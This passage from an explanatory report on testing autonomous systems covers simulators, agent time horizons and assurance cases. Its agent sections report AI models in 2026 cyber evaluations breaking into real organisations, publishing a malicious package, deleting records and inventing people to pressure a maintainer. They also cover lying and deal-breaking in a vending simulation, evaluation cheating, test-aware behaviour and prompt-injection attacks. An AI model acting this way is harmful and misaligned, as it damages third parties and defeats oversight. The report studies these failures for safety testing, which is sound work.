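Lambertenghi and colleagues explain in their 2026 review that the guidelines recommend comparing virtual and physical tests, and justifying any use of the simulator beyond the scenarios compared. They consider it an open question which comparisons are enough to support a particular claim. Two manufacturers could therefore accept very different amounts of error and both argue that their simulators are credible.

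The US military accredits a simulator separately for each use. Under Department of Defense Instruction 5000.61, engineers first verify that the simulator works as designed and validate it against the real world. An official then formally decides whether it is acceptable for that use. The coast guard might accredit its simulator for testing whether the boat gives way correctly in waves of up to two metres, but not for testing whether the boat's radar detects a wooden fishing boat in heavy rain.

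The 2025 guidebook recommends government-owned simulators, so that a system's developer does not also control the tests. It advises testers to compare the spread of results as well as the average. A simulator could give the right average distance between a car and a pedestrian but too little variation, and so fail to reproduce near misses. Engineers should keep updating the models as the system and its surroundings change.

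Accepting a simulator for a narrow purpose can make the evidence clearer. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, lets manufacturers assume perfect perception in its virtual tests, which it combines with physical checks. The virtual results are evidence of how the car responds to a hazard it has detected, but not of whether it would detect the hazard.

### From simulator to fighter aircraft

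The X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, shows how much can change between simulation and a real machine. In August 2020, DARPA held a contest in which AI programs fought simulated dogfights. The winner, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5-0 in the simulator. The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, and the program relied heavily on head-on gun attacks, which training rules forbid because of the collision risk.

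In December 2022, AI programs trained in simulation flew the X-62A against simulated opponents. DARPA reported some differences from the simulated results but no major problems. By September 2023, the aircraft was flying against a real, piloted F-16, as close as 2,000 feet. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take control but did not need to during the dogfights.

Programs trained in simulation could fly and manoeuvre a real fighter, but they now had to obey rules on safe distances and flight limits that the contest had not enforced. The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights.

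DARPA has not published who won the real dogfights, so outsiders cannot compare the results with the simulated score. The flights also reveal little about how often the software fails. Even without an accident, 21 flights rule out only accident rates above about 13% per flight, and that calculation treats all the software versions as if they were the same.

### Conditions with no field data

A basic objection to relying on simulation is that engineers can validate a simulator only where they have field data. Those data come mostly from ordinary conditions, but engineers need simulation most for storms, crashes and attacks, where they have little or no data. The small-car experiments support this, because the simulator that matched reality on the easy course was wrong on the hard one.

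Simulator errors matter less when testers use simulation to find faults. Testers can check a simulated collision on a track, and if the simulator was wrong, they have lost only some time. But when a system passes a test in a simulated storm, they have no failure to investigate and may accept the result without checking it.

Engineers can also validate parts of a simulator in conditions too dangerous or rare for testing the whole system. Some researchers put sensors in chambers with artificial rain and fog, and the coast guard could measure how a model hull moves in a wave tank. Validating the parts separately does not test how they interact. Errors in the simulated radar and the simulated waves might each be harmless alone but cause a wrong result together.

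Some models extend to new conditions better than others. The equations for a hull's motion rest on physical laws that also apply in larger waves, although engineers may have to add effects that were negligible in small ones. A model of how fishing crews steer, or a world model trained on calm water, has no comparable basis for predictions in new conditions.

The coast guard can test how well its simulator predicts conditions outside the data used to adjust it. Suppose it has adjusted the simulator using trials in waves of up to two metres. It could record the simulator's predictions for three-metre waves, then send the boat out in such waves and compare the results. Accurate predictions would give it some evidence for trusting the simulator a little beyond three metres, while errors would show how quickly the simulator loses accuracy beyond two.

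When no trial is possible, testers can vary the uncertain parts of the simulator across their plausible range. If the boat avoids a collision whether its radar loses 10% or 60% of its range in heavy rain, the exact figure does not matter. If it passes at 10% and fails at 60%, the simulation is inconclusive, and the coast guard needs to measure the radar in heavy rain before it accepts the boat.

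## How are long-running AI software agents tested?

An AI software agent is a language model that can use tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. The model reads its task, takes an action, reads the result and acts again, until it finishes or someone stops it. An agent's surroundings are also software, so testers don't need to simulate physical details such as tyres or radar echoes. But as with cars and boats, attackers can tamper with an agent's inputs, in this case by writing text that it reads. An agent may also work for hours or days, which gives mistakes time to build up.

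### How long a task can an agent do?

METR, a US research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures an agent's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined this as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and then ran models on the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. The curve can be written as

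P(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people. A model might finish a ten-hour task in 20 minutes, so a ten-hour horizon is not evidence that the model can run for ten hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented results for public models on an updated set of tasks. METR had added some tasks that take people far longer than the original ones and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to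 design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

Long horizons are hard to measure because few test tasks are long enough. Of the 228 tasks that METR (2026) was using in January, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) estimates a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimates of how long the tasks take people are also uncertain, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in them could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is better established than any single horizon figure.

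A 50% success rate shows that an agent can do a task, but not that it can do it dependably. METR's February 2026 estimates of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon were 14.5 hours at 50% success but only 63 minutes at 80%. The other rows in this table come from the curve with *k* set to about 0.53, the value that fits those two estimates.

| Required success rate | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
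| 50% | 14.5 hours |
| 80% | 63 minutes |
| 95% | 3 minutes |
| 99% | 9 seconds |

The last two rows extrapolate the curve well beyond the points used to calculate it, so nine seconds is not a reliable estimate. They still show that a 50% horizon implies little about work that has to succeed nearly every time.

Everyday work may also be harder than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-based estimates of AI time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on AI performance in their own work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam derived the METR-based estimates partly from a different index of AI capability.

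### Do errors add up?

If a run has *n* steps and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that every step succeeds is *p*ⁿ. With 100 steps and a 99% chance of success at each, the chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 100-step run to succeed 90% of the time, the agent could fail only about one step in 950.

This calculation assumes that any error ruins the run. In practice, an agent that writes a faulty program can run it, read the error message and fix the fault. If the agent makes an error with probability *e* at each step and corrects a share *r* of its errors, then

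P(run succeeds) = (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

If an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step and any uncorrected error makes the task fail, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. Correcting 90% of its errors raises that to about 90%, but the success rate falls back to about 37% when the task takes 1,000 steps.

METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 don't fit a constant risk per step either. The model had a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 63 minutes. If every hour of work carried the same risk, the 80% horizon would be 4.7 hours. The model failed more short tasks than a constant risk would predict, and the fitted curve also predicts more success on very long ones. A likely reason is that some tasks, however short, need a skill the model lacks, while on others it can recover from most of its mistakes.

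An agent can recover from some mistakes, for example by rewriting a faulty program, but it can't unsend an email or restore records that nobody backed up. Testers need to count harmful actions separately from failed tasks, because an agent can complete its task after doing damage it can't undo.

### Running a shop

Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, has an agent run a simulated vending machine business. In the first version, from early 2025, the agent started with $500, and Andon Labs ran each model five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average net worth of about $2,200, but in its worst run it sold nothing and finished with $476. Failures typically began with a small mistake, such as treating an order as delivered before it arrived. Some agents then stopped running the business and rarely recovered. In one run, the agent tried to report the machine's $2 daily fee to the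 FBI as a crime.

The second version simulates a year and includes dishonest suppliers, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The agent processes many millions of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The main score is the average of five runs. If an agent stays solvent in all five, a tester can claim with 95% confidence only that it would stay solvent at least 55% of the time. The simulated year also takes much less than a year to run, so the test can reveal an agent that loses track of its records but not a server fault that takes months to develop.

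In a competitive version in summer 2026, three models ran rival vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, and would rank first on a score based only on balance. It also broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). The early agents failed because they lost track of their task, whereas this one stayed on task for a year and made money dishonestly.

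Scores in other fields have the same weakness. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating in all of its evaluations of models' hacking ability.

Andon Labs also worked with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, on a real shop in Anthropic's offices. In the first phase of the experiment, called Project Vend, an agent ran the shop for about a month in 2025. It found suppliers and handled requests but lost money, because its mistakes added up and customers talked it into discounts. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) explains that results improved in the second phase, after the team introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles. The team made these changes together, so nobody can tell which of them helped. Real customers also pressured the agent in unscripted ways. In late 2025, Wall Street Journal journalists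 trying a version of it used forged company documents to persuade it to give stock away.

### Instructions hidden in ordinary text

Attackers can mislead an agent without talking to it by putting instructions in the text it reads. Suppose the coast guard uses an agent to read emails from fishing crews and update the charts on its boat. One email could contain a line telling the agent to delete a reef. The agent may follow that instruction, just as the robots followed printed signs.

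To test whether an agent will follow an attacker's instructions, evaluators give it an ordinary task and plant an instruction in something it will read, such as an email. They then record whether it did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's. They need both results because an agent could resist the attack by ignoring every email, but it would then fail tasks that require reading email.

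The largest public test so far was a competition that the security company Gray Swan held in early 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules, some by typing to an agent directly and others by hiding text in its data. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, more than 60,000 in total, and nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. Developers have since replaced those models, so the rates are out of date, but repetition still favours the attacker, and a longer run gives more opportunities. An agent that works for 30 hours may read thousands of web pages, compared with perhaps three for an agent on a five-minute task. If the agent copies a planted instruction into its notes, the instruction can affect the rest of the run.

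The attacker may also be another agent. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which an agent, as part of a more serious incident, left hidden instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might find and follow them.

### Tests that reached real systems

Evaluators often test hacking ability with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' real systems during such exercises. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

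In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident, which its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. In all four, the agent was told it had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the tests and left the connection open. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the agent used a password that leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.
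- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts, having concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack.
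- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon its task and could not.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. By September, it considered that reasoning biased. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly judged that it was dealing with real systems in only about 1% of its actions.

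Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in this run. It reached the real internet at about action 30 and settled on its plan by action 70, but did not publish the package until about action 1,400. A test that ended after 1,000 actions would have recorded attempts to open email accounts and get a phone number, but no published attack.

The model's answers about its situation also changed. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after choosing its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the package was released. Interviewing the model early in the run would have falsely reassured testers about its later answers.

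Another experiment contradicts the assumption of independent steps. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read before acting, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". A wrong step can make the next one more likely, so error rates measured in short runs may underestimate those in long ones.

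AISI's incident had a different cause. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, so that they would have a real attacker's tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. They found that an agent had tried to add malicious code to a public software project and had invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and has found no real-world harm.

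AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. If the runs were independent, nine in 43 would suggest that Mythos 5 takes unsanctioned actions in about 10% to 36% of runs. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and public messages that later agents found and used.

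The exercise was partly at fault, because in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete within its limits. But agents also broke the limits in runs where the instructions were correct.

### Does behaviour in a test predict behaviour outside it?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and such recognition is common. Failure First, a site that analysed Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a rate of about 29% for test awareness that the model did not state. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes (closed environments for running untrusted software) had worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity.

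The zero-failure rule provides weaker evidence when an agent can recognise tests. Suppose testers complete 300 runs without a harmful action and claim that the rate of harmful actions is below 1%. If the agent recognised 90% of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only 30 runs provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the upper limit on the rate rises to about 10%. Longer tests are more likely to be recognised. If each hour has a 5% chance of containing a clue that gives the test away, the chance of recognition is 5% for a one-hour test and 79% for a 30-hour test.

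In the incidents of 2026, models made the opposite error and treated the real world as a test. This changes how testers should interpret bad behaviour in a simulation. One could argue that such behaviour is weak evidence of how a model would act in the real world, just as someone who crashes for fun in a racing game may drive carefully to work. Some of Anthropic's results support this. Mythos 5 stopped trying to upload its package to a server when a line in the data explicitly identified the server as being on the public internet. But less explicit signs barely changed what it did, although they made it more likely to write that the target might be real.

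*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's own study of the incident, found stronger evidence against the excuse. In simulated copies of the exercise, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. The study recommends that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible, because a model that wrongly concludes it is in a simulation can do the same damage as one that disregards harm to real people.

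Good behaviour is harder to interpret. In Anthropic's replica of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the test. Anthropic has some evidence for the training explanation, since adding exercises in good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. It also says it is cautious about applying the replica's results to the real world.

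### Containing the tests

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. It resumed most of its testing around 1 October 2026, after making three changes described in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026). Staff now have to justify internet access for each test and limit what an agent can reach. AISI now monitors each test as it runs, whereas in July general security software raised the alert after the fact. AISI also reviews the design of each exercise, including whether an agent can solve it by the intended route. AISI (2026) says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

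These safeguards make tests less realistic. An agent that can reach only a short list of websites has fewer chances to do harm, so evaluators have less opportunity to learn whether it would. The agent may also infer from the restrictions that it is being tested. Evaluators can build convincing copies of outside services, but a copy of the internet good enough to deceive a capable agent for 30 hours would be hard to make.

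Developers also have little time for testing before a release. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before giving its staff wider use of Claude Mythos Preview as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use inside the company. The longest run in Anthropic's incidents lasted 34 hours, so the review was too short to include even one run of that length.

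## How do test results become grounds for trust?

A 14-day trial or a 24-hour review can support a decision to use a system only if there are good reasons to think the result applies to what the system will do next. An assurance case sets out those reasons so that other people can check them.

### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case has a top claim, such as "the boat can safely patrol this area for 60 days", and narrower sub-claims that support it. The argument explains, step by step, why the evidence, such as test logs, establishes the sub-claims and why the sub-claims establish the top claim. Assumptions are claims the developer relies on without evidence, for example that fishing boats will show lights at night.

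A defeater is a reason why part of an assurance case might fail. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes defeaters that attack a claim, the evidence or the reasoning. Suppose the coast guard claims that its boat keeps clear of other vessels, and its evidence is a log of 100 encounters without a near miss.

- An officer who saw the boat nearly hit a dinghy has a reason to think the claim is false (a rebutting defeater).
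- If the boat's own radar produced the log, the log omits any vessel that the radar missed, so the evidence is unreliable (an undermining defeater).
- If all 100 encounters took place in daylight, the log may be accurate, but the claim does not follow for the night (an undercutting defeater).

### Recording doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose a stricter way to build such cases. Every step should be deductive, so that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. For example, showing that the boat handles every hazard on the developer's list does not establish that it handles every hazard. The developer also has to claim that the list is complete, which reviewers can then challenge.

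Bloomfield and Rushby's approach also separates what a test measured from what the developer concludes. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) illustrates this with American aircraft in the Second World War. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The higher figure did not justify armouring the fuselage, because the count covered only planes that had survived. Most planes hit in the engine had not come back, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting armour where the survivors had no holes. A fleet operator could make the same mistake by studying only the boats that returned with their logs.

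Anyone reviewing an Assurance 2.0 case can attach a doubt to any part of it, and the claims that depend on that part then count as unsupported. The developers can show that the doubt is mistaken, change the system or the argument, or accept the doubt as residual, which requires showing that little harm would follow if they were wrong. The method doesn't specify how much residual doubt is too much. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that practitioners have to set such thresholds themselves.

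UL 4600 raises many doubts in advance through lists of prompts that ANSI, the US standards body, calls extensive. Developers can leave out some prompts only if they record why. They should also add their own prompts, since the standard describes its lists as incomplete and its requirements as possibly insufficient, as GlobalSpec shows. UL, its publisher, says the standard sets no acceptable level of risk.

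*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts on the development team assess its technical substance. An assessor could therefore confirm that a boatbuilder has answered a prompt about ice without establishing that the answer is right.

### How Waymo decides that a release is ready

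Waymo makes a new readiness decision for every software version, major hardware change, new mode of operation or significant expansion of its driving conditions, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the twelve criteria Waymo uses, which include predicted collision rates compared with human drivers, compliance with traffic rules, cybersecurity, behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists, and how often cars stop where they shouldn't.

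At Waymo, a specialist responsible for each method reports its results, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The board weighs the criteria by judgement because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet combine such different risks into one number. Favarò and colleagues do not give the targets for each criterion, so outsiders can see what Waymo examines but not how good the results have to be.

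Waymo's safety case explains how test results become grounds for trust and raises doubts about that process. Safety experts at Waymo who did not develop the methods write the case, and another Waymo reviewer checks their work for bias. Three months after publishing the criteria, Waymo produced the release that led its cars to pass stopped school buses. Compliance with traffic rules was already a criterion, so the failure lay in how Waymo tested or judged compliance.

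*Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) argues that Waymo's top claim, the absence of unreasonable risk, is too weak a goal. In Koopman's view, it means only that a car is not dangerous enough to recall. He compares this to calling food non-toxic, which doesn't make it edible.

### A case for the patrol boat

The coast guard might choose this top claim: "On a 60-day patrol of its assigned area, in waves of up to three metres, the boat has at least a 90% chance of finishing without a serious failure, and an attacker with a smuggler's resources cannot make it leave the area or hit another vessel." The table divides it into sub-claims.

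| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | What the 14-day trial leaves unsupported | Test to fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% of patrols finish without a serious failure | Statistical trials | The boat did not complete even one patrol | 29 full patrols in a row without a serious failure, in the usual mix of weather |
| The tests include the conditions the boat will meet | Coverage | Everything except calm water | Simulate all combinations of up to six conditions and repeat a sample at sea |
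| No plausible sequence of events often leads to a collision | Failure search | Nobody looked for such a sequence | Search in simulation, then stage the worst cases safely at sea |
| A smuggler cannot misdirect the boat | Attack tests | Nobody interfered with it | Give an outside team a jammer, a source of false position signals, nets and a month |
| The boat works as well on day 60 as on day 1 | Endurance runs | Days 15 to 60 | Run it for 60 days while recording memory, disk space, clock error and the state of its lenses |
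| The simulator predicts what the boat does at sea | Validated simulation | Any conditions but calm water, and any failures | Predict the results in three-metre waves, then sail in them |

The 14-day trial supports the first sub-claim very weakly. To weigh a piece of evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest comparing how likely it would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure, which Good and Turing developed for wartime codebreaking, is

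weight = log[P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if it is false)]

If the failure rate is constant, a boat that finishes 90% of its 60-day patrols would have a 98% chance of passing a 14-day trial, and a boat that finishes only half of them would have an 85% chance. The more reliable boat is therefore only 1.15 times as likely to pass. Five full patrols would separate the two much better, because the more reliable boat would complete all five 59% of the time and the other 3% of the time. If the failure rate is not constant, a 14-day trial can miss later failures entirely, as it would with a boat that always fails on day 40.

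Even if all six sub-claims were true, the top claim could still be false. The staff ashore might miss an alert in the seventh week, or the boat might sail with different software from the version tested. The coast guard has to add a sub-claim for each of these possibilities. If it plans to run ten boats, it needs a separate claim about how many could fail at once, because the top claim covers only one boat.

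### Why the evidence does not simply add up

Suppose the coast guard is 95% confident in each of the six sub-claims. If the sub-claims are independent, its confidence that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or 74%. If it assumes nothing about how they are related, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 30% (six times 5%), so its confidence that all six are true is at least 70%. To be 95% confident in the whole case, it would need to be about 99% confident in each sub-claim.

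These figures can be misleading. If the coast guard deleted the sub-claim about attacks, the result of the first calculation would rise from 74% to 77%, even though the case would be worse. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore check the logic first and use probabilities mainly to compare parts of a case. They cite a study by Graydon and Holloway, which found that all 12 published methods it examined for calculating confidence in such cases could give implausible results.

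Several results can also be wrong for the same reason. The boat's coverage tests and failure search use the same simulator. Suppose each result has a 10% chance of being misleading. If the errors were independent, both would be misleading 1% of the time. If half of each result's risk comes from the simulator, both are misleading about 5% of the time. Even with ten more results from the same simulator, the chance that all of them are misleading would stay close to 5%.

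Tests can also share an error in the pass criterion. A boat can satisfy the 50-metre rule by forcing fishing crews to swerve, so relying on that rule would spoil the coverage tests, the failure search and the sea trials. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a similar case, in which developers checked their method of judging test results on an earlier version of the system. If the requirements have since changed and nobody knows how the change affects the method, the earlier check may be worth nothing.

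A developer who designs both the system and the tests may overlook the same hazard twice. Engineers who forgot about fishing nets when writing the software will probably not put a net in the test area. An outside team that chooses its own tests is less likely to overlook the same hazards, although it may share the industry's assumptions.

A test result supports a claim most when that result would be unlikely if the claim were false. After 1,000 successful simulations, another success adds little because it would be expected even if the system were unreliable. Suppose an assessor is 50% confident that an autonomous boat is reliable, and thinks a reliable boat would certainly survive a winter trial but an unreliable one would have only a 20% chance. If the boat survives, the assessor's confidence rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83%.

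### Reducing what the tests have to prove

A runtime monitor, which steps in when the system is about to do something dangerous, can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the coast guard wants to show that its boat makes an uncorrected dangerous manoeuvre less than once in a million hours. Under the zero-failure rule, this would take 3 million hours. It could instead show that the steering software makes a dangerous manoeuvre less than once in 1,000 hours and that an independent monitor misses fewer than one in 1,000 of these. About 3,700 hours without a dangerous manoeuvre and 3,700 staged dangerous manoeuvres without a miss would give 95% confidence in both claims together.

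This saving depends on the monitor failing independently of the steering software. If one dangerous manoeuvre in ten happens because the radar failed to detect a vessel, a monitor that uses the same radar will miss all of those manoeuvres. The combined rate could then be one in 10,000 hours, 100 times the target. Tests that use only large steel ships, which the radar detects easily, would not reveal the problem.

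The monitor's response needs testing as well. A boat that stops may be safe in open water but not in a shipping lane. If the monitor stops the boat needlessly once in 100 hours, it will do so about 14 times on every patrol. A monitor can also interfere with another safeguard, as when emergency braking overrode the driver in the simulated attacks on OpenPilot. Testers therefore need to run the boat with its monitor, record missed dangers and needless stops separately, and repeat the tests when an update changes the kinds of mistakes the steering software makes.

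Narrower operating limits reduce the number of conditions to test. The coast guard could keep the boat within a day of port and in waves below one metre, and its calm trial would come closer to covering those conditions. But the boat then has to stay within those limits, so the assurance case needs evidence about weather forecasts and the boat's speed. The waters near a port may also contain more small craft that the boat could hit.

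Favarò and colleagues describe several such controls at Waymo. The company can exclude driving in denser fog from a release, introduce the release gradually, cap the fleet's mileage and allocate more miles to cities it understands better. A mileage cap limits the total harm but does not make any individual journey safer. If the evidence cannot rule out a rate of one death per 20 million miles, a cap of one million miles limits the expected number of deaths at that rate to 0.05.

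Gradual deployment also reduces how much the initial evidence has to support. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a new type of airliner at first needs only enough assurance for a few aircraft over a few months, not for its whole service life. The failure-free record of those aircraft then supports the next stage. If assessors are already 95% confident that the software has no critical faults, conservative Bayesian inference lets them expect about ten times as many failure-free hours as they have observed. They suggest that 10,000 hours of initial testing might then be adequate, compared with about a billion hours without that prior confidence.

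For an observer with no prior opinion of the boat, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 50% chance of another 14 days without a failure after the trial, but only a 19% chance of a 60-day patrol without one. The trial therefore supports another short patrol more strongly than a full one. The coast guard could lengthen patrols in steps, as long as it does not treat many short patrols as evidence about day 60.

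### Nimrod and confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan. The aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009, judged it "virtually worthless as a safety tool", according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025).

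The Nimrod safety case took almost four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. But it had a history of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, as Haddon-Cave (2017) explains in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The safety case left 40% of the risks open or poorly mitigated, including the one that caused the fire. The manufacturer wrote it without involving the crews and engineers who operated the aircraft, few of whom knew it existed. Haddon-Cave also found that safety cases for old military aircraft often described the original design and ignored the effects of age.

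Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that this problem is built into the method, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that an unbiased safety case is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. A mailing-list post headed *NYTimes* adds that reviewers have the same bias, and argues for prescriptive rules based on past experience instead. But there is little past experience with autonomous systems on which to base such rules.

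Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable if people use them properly. He recommended calling them "risk cases", keeping them short, writing them in-house and giving front-line crews a major role. In its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the UK's Military Aviation Authority now asks for an argument maintained throughout an aircraft's life, because too many cases had become stores of documents with no clear connection to a claim.

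Independent review is the most common reply to the charge of bias, and it can fail when the developer withholds information from the reviewer. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* records that the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser in the Nimrod case. According to the official summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer did not disclose how many hazards were still open, and falsely reassured both its customer and QinetiQ. Reviewers need access to the raw results and enough authority to refuse approval.

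Bloomfield and Rushby propose another reply, a countercase in which a separate team tries to show that the system is unsafe. The team needs only one strong defeater to succeed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* lists "personal bias has affected the case" as a possible defeater. But developers can record objections that are easy to answer, so a long list of refuted defeaters does not by itself make a case strong.

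Developers can also state in advance what would make them withdraw a system. The coast guard might recall its boats if one comes within 50 metres of another vessel twice in a patrol, or if a sensor wears faster than the endurance tests predicted. Waymo's criteria allow it to suspend its service partly or completely, but it decides when to do so, and it rejected the Austin school district's request for a partial pause. A published condition, such as any illegal pass after a fix, would have given Waymo less discretion. There is little direct evidence on how many accidents these safeguards prevent.

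### Do people rely on systems as much as the tests justify?

A sound assurance case produces justified trust only if users rely on the system to the degree the case supports, and experiments suggest that they often don't. In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room, then filled the building with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 followed the robot when it led them towards an exit, although half had just seen it navigate badly.

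People can also rely on a system too little. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use its forecasts, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. Telling people the test results helps only partly. Ming Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that a model's stated accuracy affected how much people trusted it, but the effect depended on how accurate the model seemed in use. A short run of good or bad luck could therefore affect people's trust more than the results of a large test.

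Car owners show a similar mismatch outside the laboratory. In a 2022 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 53% of regular users of General Motors' Super Cruise and 42% of regular users of Tesla's Autopilot said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. Both systems required constant supervision. The survey recorded what drivers said, so it doesn't show how often they stopped watching the road.

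None of these studies compared how much trained operators relied on a system in each condition with its measured failure rate in that condition. The coast guard would need this comparison, and could make it by recording how often its staff check the boat's reports in each type of weather. If tests show that the boat misidentifies one vessel in 1,000 in clear weather and one in 20 in heavy rain, staff should check far more often in rain. If they check equally often in both, their reliance does not reflect the test results, and the coast guard could change the display to show the error rate for the current weather.

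## What investment would adequate testing need?

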